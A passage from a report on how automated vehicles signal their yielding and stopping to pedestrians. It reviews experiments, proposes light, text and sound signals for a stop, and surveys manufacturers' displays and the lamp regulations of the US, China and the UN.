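A car's light, text and voice can all give the same message and still not match its movement. People responded to this mismatch differently in the experiments described earlier. Pedestrians on Dey and colleagues' test track relied on the car's movement rather than the signals, while in Leeds a third of participants stepped out in front of a car whose light falsely showed that it was yielding.

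An online experiment found that people considered both the vehicle's light signal and its movement. Lau, Jipp and Oehl (2022), in *Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians*, showed 149 people aged 19 to 71 films of a small car and a bus approaching at 30 km/h in a space that pedestrians and vehicles share. The vehicle either braked or kept its speed. Its light band was off, lit steadily to show only that the vehicle was automated, or pulsing to show that it would yield. In some films the band pulsed even though the vehicle kept its speed.

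With the band dark, willingness to cross in front of the small car averaged 1.89 out of 7 when the car kept its speed and 3.96 when it braked. With the band pulsing, the averages were 3.55 and 5.75. The pulse therefore raised willingness to cross about as much when it falsely signalled braking (1.7 points) as when the car really braked (1.8 points), and the false pulse raised it nearly as much as real braking did without a pulse (2.1 points). The results for the bus were similar. The false pulse also raised perceived safety, from 2.4 to 3.6 for the car and from 2.4 to 3.7 for the bus.

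People who were more willing to cross in front of a vehicle with a false signal also tended to say that the light had helped them decide (correlation of 0.81 for the car and 0.73 for the bus). Willingness to cross was much less correlated with how much they said the vehicle's movement had helped (0.24 for the car and 0.30 for the bus).

Lau and colleagues had expected people to go by the vehicle's movement, and the conditions may explain why they did not. The pulse began when the vehicle was 25 m away, and the film ended when it was 11 m away. At 30 km/h that takes 1.7 s, which is little more than one pulse and hardly long enough to be sure that the vehicle was not braking. Participants on the test track, by contrast, faced a real car and could keep adjusting their answers as it came closer. People probably follow the movement when they have time to see it and reason to check, and rely on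 the signal when they have to decide at once. The average of 3.55 is also below the middle of the scale, so many participants would still have waited.

Signals from neighbouring cars can conflict as well. Ye and colleagues found that when the car in front of pedestrians had no signal, the pedestrians tended to rely on the signals of cars in other lanes, which were not yielding to them. The researchers recommend that vehicles in all lanes use the same types of signal.

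None of these experiments tested a car whose own signals contradicted each other, such as a panel reading "STOPPED" while a voice announced that the car was leaving. In the interviews about the light, bell and drone, most viewers reported following one signal and tuning out the others, but some chose the light and others the bell. This suggests that two people standing side by side could act on opposite messages without noticing the contradiction that might have warned them.

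### Signals for one stop

The table at the end of this section applies the three conditions to the worked stop, using the switching times proposed earlier. The light pulses while the car is giving way and is otherwise steady. It pulses the same way whether the car is slowing or stopped, but anyone who can see the light can also see the car, and the word shows the change from slowing to stopped.

The voice says only the word on the panel. It repeats that word until the state changes, so people hear the current message whenever the car comes within earshot. "Slowing" is safer than "stopping", which can be mistaken for "stopped" when someone hears only the first syllable. "Leaving" is untested, but it is short and avoids the word "go". A fairly deep voice would help, since one participant pointed out that people with high-frequency hearing loss struggle to hear a high-pitched one.

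Some people who miss the words still hear the chime. It sounds only after the car has stopped, because some of the film viewers took the bell as permission to go, and the bell in the film began before the car started to brake. If noise drowns out a chime or word, the pedestrian waits longer than necessary, which is safer than crossing too early.

The symbols are the weakest part. They show the car because people take a walking figure as advice to cross. But people often misread pictures of cars, so the symbols should appear only with the word.

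Every channel has to end its "stopped" message before the car moves off. If a panel or loudspeaker keeps giving that message, the car should stay where it is.

| Vehicle state | Light | Word | Symbol | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, not yielding | Steady | None | None | Tyres and motor only |
| Slowing for someone (from 0.2 s after braking starts) | Pulsing | SLOWING | Car approaching a line | "Slowing", repeated until the car stops |
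| Stopped for someone (from 6.3 s) | Pulsing | STOPPED | Car standing at the line | Chime and "Stopped", repeated while the car waits |
| About to move (at least 2 s before the wheels turn) | Steady | LEAVING | Car with an arrow crossing the line | "Leaving", repeated until the car moves, with no chime |

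## What vehicles on the road show and what the rules permit

The signals in that table need a panel that can display different words, a light that can pulse and a loudspeaker, none of which is hard to fit to a car. According to Tran and colleagues, 64% of the 70 concepts in an early survey needed only widely available technology such as light strips. Whether pedestrians meet cars that signal slowing and having stopped differently depends less on the technology than on what operators choose to fit and on lighting laws, most of which predate driverless cars.

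### What people outside can see

Google's *Pedestrian notifications* (2015) is a patent on a system for telling pedestrians what a car is doing or is about to do. Google applied for it on 3 December 2013 and received it on 10 February 2015, before most researchers had taken up the subject. The car's sensors detect someone about to cross, its computer decides whether to stop, slow down or yield, and a sign, lights or a loudspeaker then shows or announces the decision. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, now owns the patent, and it should run until September 2032. If a standard made such a system compulsory, other makers might need a licence, depending on the patent's exact claims.

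Axios' *AV rollouts advancing, but their signals remain a work in progress* (2018) reported that companies were trying different signals. Ford's test cars had a screen above the windscreen that blinked differently for different movements. Drive.ai's robotaxis in Dallas showed English text on their sides, and Uber was considering flashing lights, sounds and projections. Waymo's cars had no special signals.

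Waymo's first external display used moving LEDs on the roof dome to help riders pick out their own car, as its designers explained for SF Design Week. By 2023 the dome also showed messages to other people. TechSpot's *Waymo driverless cars will introduce new visual cues to state their intentions* describes shifting grey and white rectangles, which mean the car intends to yield to pedestrians, and a yellow pedestrian symbol, which means someone is crossing. The dome also shows people nearby that a rider is getting out (Waymo, 2023).

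The rectangles mean that the car has decided to yield, and no further message shows that it has stopped. The message that a rider is getting out comes closest, because a car with an open door will stay where it is for a while, but that message is mainly a warning for cyclists. The yellow symbol is most useful to a driver behind who cannot see why the car has stopped. A second pedestrian at the kerb might read it as advice to cross, as some of Xu's participants read the walking figure.

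Tran and colleagues describe the external signalling of Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, as minimal, with coloured lights and ordinary turn signals. The company's vehicle can drive equally well in either direction, so its shape doesn't show pedestrians which way it will set off. They have to work that out from the lamps, which are white at the leading end and red at the trailing end.

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with Model Y cars that had lettering on the doors but no panel or light to signal to pedestrians. Its Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals and seats two people side by side, so a pedestrian could easily mistake a passenger for the driver.

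Mercedes-Benz has fitted turquoise lamps that show when the car is driving itself. They are in the front and rear light clusters and in the turn signals on the door mirrors, according to a Croatian newspaper article, *U Europu stižu tirkizna svjetla na autima* (Cesar, 2026). They come on when the driver activates Drive Pilot, a system that drives the car but can prompt the driver to take over again. Mercedes may test the lamps in Germany until July 2028. Drive Pilot works only in the right-hand lane of German motorways, at up to 95 km/h, and German law bans pedestrians from motorways. The lamps therefore signal almost only to other drivers, and they look the same whether the car is moving or standing in a traffic jam.

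In China, the robotaxi operators Baidu Apollo and Pony.ai rely mainly on the movement of their cars to signal to pedestrians, and Tran and colleagues found no publicly documented display in wide use on either fleet. WeRide uses an ordinary horn, in keeping with local driving habits. Comparing how people cross in front of these cars and in front of Waymo's would be a better test of whether motion alone is enough than another simulator study. It would have to allow for differences in traffic and driving habits between the countries.

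### Lamps that show only that automation is on

Regulators have so far concentrated on showing whether a computer is driving. On 23 October 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed to allow cyan marker lamps on automated vehicles, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps* (2026). According to Potter's *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*, the lamps would be optional, and a car could have four to eight of them, each at least 15 inches (38 cm) above the ground. They would come on only when the system is driving and nobody has to watch the road. The agency will take comments for 30 days after the notice appears in the Federal Register and then decide whether to go ahead.

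The draft would not allow marker lamps to change with the vehicle's state, because all of them have to switch on and off together and burn steadily. In the worked example of a stop from 48 km/h, they would look the same from the start of braking to the standstill. The draft also forbids extra cyan lights along the body. Many of the experiments in this report used a cyan band that pulses when the car yields, so a maker would probably have to change the band's colour to sell that design in the United States.

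Reserving a colour for one meaning makes sense because, if cyan meant "automated" on one car and "yielding" on another, some pedestrians would step out in front of a car that was driving itself but not yielding. In China, Li Auto introduced self-driving lamps in the same colour, turquoise, in 2022, and most Chinese brands followed. Carscoops' *China Is Banning The Turquoise Self-Driving Lights That Were Never Actually Legal* (2026) reports that the industry ministry has ordered makers to stop fitting them because the national lamp standard allows only white, yellow, amber and red. Road users had also complained that the lamps were too bright, and some makers had put them at eye level. The ministry had yet to decide what to do about the hundreds of thousands of cars that already have them.

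Most of those Chinese cars had driver-assistance systems, which a person must supervise. Under the US draft, the same colour would mean that nobody needs to watch the road, so a traveller who had learned what a turquoise lamp means in Shanghai would misread it in Phoenix.

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | What it means for a display |
|---|---|---|
| US lamp standard, FMVSS 108 | In force | Limits colours, positions and flashing |
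| US draft on marker lamps | Proposed in October 2026 | Steady cyan, to show only that automation is driving |
| Canadian lamp standard, CMVSS 108 | In force | Limits colours, positions and flashing |
| UN Regulation No. 149 | In force | Road projections may use only white symbols |
| Chinese lamp standard, GB 4785 | In force since July 2020 | White, yellow, amber and red only |
| Chinese draft on marker lamps | Draft from 2023 | Specifies lamps for automated driving |
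| Singapore's rules for trials | Dating from 2024 | Distinctive lighting to show automated mode |
| SAE J3134, from a US engineering society | Voluntary, 2019 | Marker lamps to show automated status |

A working group of the UN Economic Commission for Europe met in Geneva on 20 October 2026 to discuss how to regulate lamps that identify automated driving. Cesar reports that the group aims to set one standard for the lamps' colour, brightness and position for all makers.

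### What the older lamp rules leave open

The US standard was written for bulbs that do one job each. It lets drivers flash their headlamps as a signal but requires most other lamps, except turn signals and hazard lights, to burn steadily. It also bans added equipment that makes the required lamps less effective. Waymo's dome shows that a changing display can operate on American roads, but a bumper strip that pulses beside the headlamps and turn signals would be harder to defend under these rules than a roof panel.

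Flashing headlamps are thus the only familiar yield signal that the standard clearly permits. Drivers have long used them, which may explain both why they are legal and why they are ambiguous. In the experiments described earlier, they saved people time but also led some to step out in front of a car that was not yielding.

UN Regulation No. 149 applies in Europe and many other countries, but not in the United States. It would rule out several of the projections described earlier, including the green zebra crossing that appeared once a car had stopped and the amber and green crosswalks that Bellet and colleagues tested. Tran and colleagues note that the regulation does not specify the shape of the symbols. A white zebra crossing would satisfy the colour rule, but it would look like a painted one, where pedestrians expect every car to give way. A white line on the road at the planned stopping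 point carries less risk.

White is the only colour that fits the UN projection rule, the Chinese lamp standard and the usual requirements for the front of a car in the United States, so a maker who wanted one text panel for all these markets would do best to use white letters. In the 2019 survey, "WALK" in white did almost as well as in green. However, white letters near the headlamps are harder to pick out at night.

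Letter size is a smaller obstacle than colour. Some researchers apply the minimum letter height in ISO 9241-303, a standard for electronic displays, to text on vehicles, although others doubt that it suits such long viewing distances. The minimum is 16 minutes of arc, about a quarter of a degree, or 14 cm at 30 m. At that height, "SLOWING" in capitals would be about 85 cm wide, which would fit across the grille of most cars.

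### What ISO advises

ISO has gone further than lawmakers in considering what a display should convey. ISO/TR 23049 (2018) is a technical report, which informs designers but sets no requirements. ISO/PAS 23735 (2025) is a publicly available specification, a provisional standard that companies can choose to follow. Neither has legal force unless a law refers to it.

The ISO guidance described earlier limits a display to three messages that match the vehicle's motion and don't tell anyone what to do. "SLOWING", "STOPPED" and "LEAVING" would fit these limits. The guidance rules out "WALK". It also fits poorly with announcing a stop early, because "WILL STOP" doesn't match the motion of a car that is still holding its speed.

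Waymo's dome already shows four kinds of message, counting the identifier for riders, the rectangles, the yellow symbol and the warning about a rider getting out. They are for different people, so it matters whether the limit of three applies to each audience or to the whole vehicle. A pedestrian sees all four on the same dome and has to work out which to ignore, and that is an argument for counting them together.

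ISO also registered a project in 2021 on how to evaluate the behaviour of road users who encounter these displays. Standardised tests might help the field as much as standardised lamps, since researchers still measure "ready to cross" in ways that make their results impossible to combine.

### Does it matter who is driving?

Marker lamps are worth having if people outside need to know whether a computer is in control. Researchers at Chemnitz University of Technology and the Technical University of Berlin tested part of that assumption with an automated shuttle on a Chemnitz campus in July and August 2026. idw's press release *How Should Automated Vehicles Interact with Pedestrians?* (2 October 2026) gives the first results of two studies.

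In one study, a shuttle approached participants at different speeds in what appeared to be one of three modes: automated, driven by a person on board, or driven remotely by a person. Participants generally rated the encounter as safe, comfortable and efficient, and their ratings did not differ significantly between modes. At higher speeds they felt slightly less safe and comfortable but rated the encounter as more efficient.

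The other study varied the braking profile and the distance at which the shuttle stopped. Both substantially influenced how people perceived the encounter. The researchers conclude that how a vehicle slows down and where it stops matter as much as whether it stops.

These are early results from ratings of a single shuttle, and a difference that was not statistically significant may still be real. But they agree with the Braunschweig experiment, where a light that showed only that a van was automated did not reassure people. Together, the two experiments suggest that a mode lamp will do little to help pedestrians decide whether to cross. It may help police officers, or drivers puzzled by seeing someone read a book behind the wheel.

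The braking study supports the case for relying on motion alone. It could be the basis for a standard that limits how late a car may brake for a pedestrian and how close it may stop. Pedestrians would not have to learn new signals, and people could understand the car's motion whatever language they speak, though blind people could not see it. Such a standard would be harder to write than one for lamps, because a good stop depends on speed, road surface and the traffic behind. Makers could still add a display under this standard.

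### One code or several

Tran and colleagues propose a layered design in which regulators would fix only the basic display. For marker lamps, regulators would set the colour, brightness, timing, mounting position and conditions for switching on and off. Tran and colleagues expect agreement to take time, since turn signals and brake lights began as optional additions to hand signals and became uniform only gradually. They also argue against making one complete design compulsory, because that could exclude forms of communication that later prove necessary.

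Caution about fixing a design too early is reasonable, given how little evidence there is on busy streets and on failures. The codes that Axios described in 2018 also did not last. Apple bought Drive.ai in 2019, Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, and Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022. If regulators had adopted any of those codes, they would have had a standard that no maker was using.

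The objection to optional additions is that they produce the jumble of signals a standard is meant to prevent. Suppose a pedestrian needs ten encounters to learn a signal, and one automated car a day stops for them. If all makers used the same code, the pedestrian would learn it in ten days. If five makers had equal shares of the traffic and each used its own code, learning any one of them would take about 50 days. The code of a maker with one car in fifty would take 500 days. Until then, the pedestrian would probably interpret the rare car's signal using the code of the more common cars. They could then mistake "I am about to drive" for "I have stopped", as the three cyan strips compared earlier show.

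The layered scheme can answer this objection only if the compulsory layer includes the message that people act on. Regulators are putting the driving mode there instead. Signals for slowing or stopped would then be optional, and each maker could design its own, so the scheme would standardise the information that pedestrians seem to need least. It would be better to require a single yield signal, with a common form and a common rule that it must turn off before the car starts moving again. Makers could then add "SLOWING" and "STOPPED" without changing what the basic signal means, and a pedestrian who ignored the words would lose some time but would not be misled.

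Optional signals put blind pedestrians at the greatest disadvantage because they cannot watch the car instead. An audible signal is useful to them only if they can rely on it. Waymo has a melody that helps riders with low vision find their car, but it does not help a blind person cross in front of it. If sound remains optional, silence could mean either that the car is not stopping or that its maker did not fit a loudspeaker.
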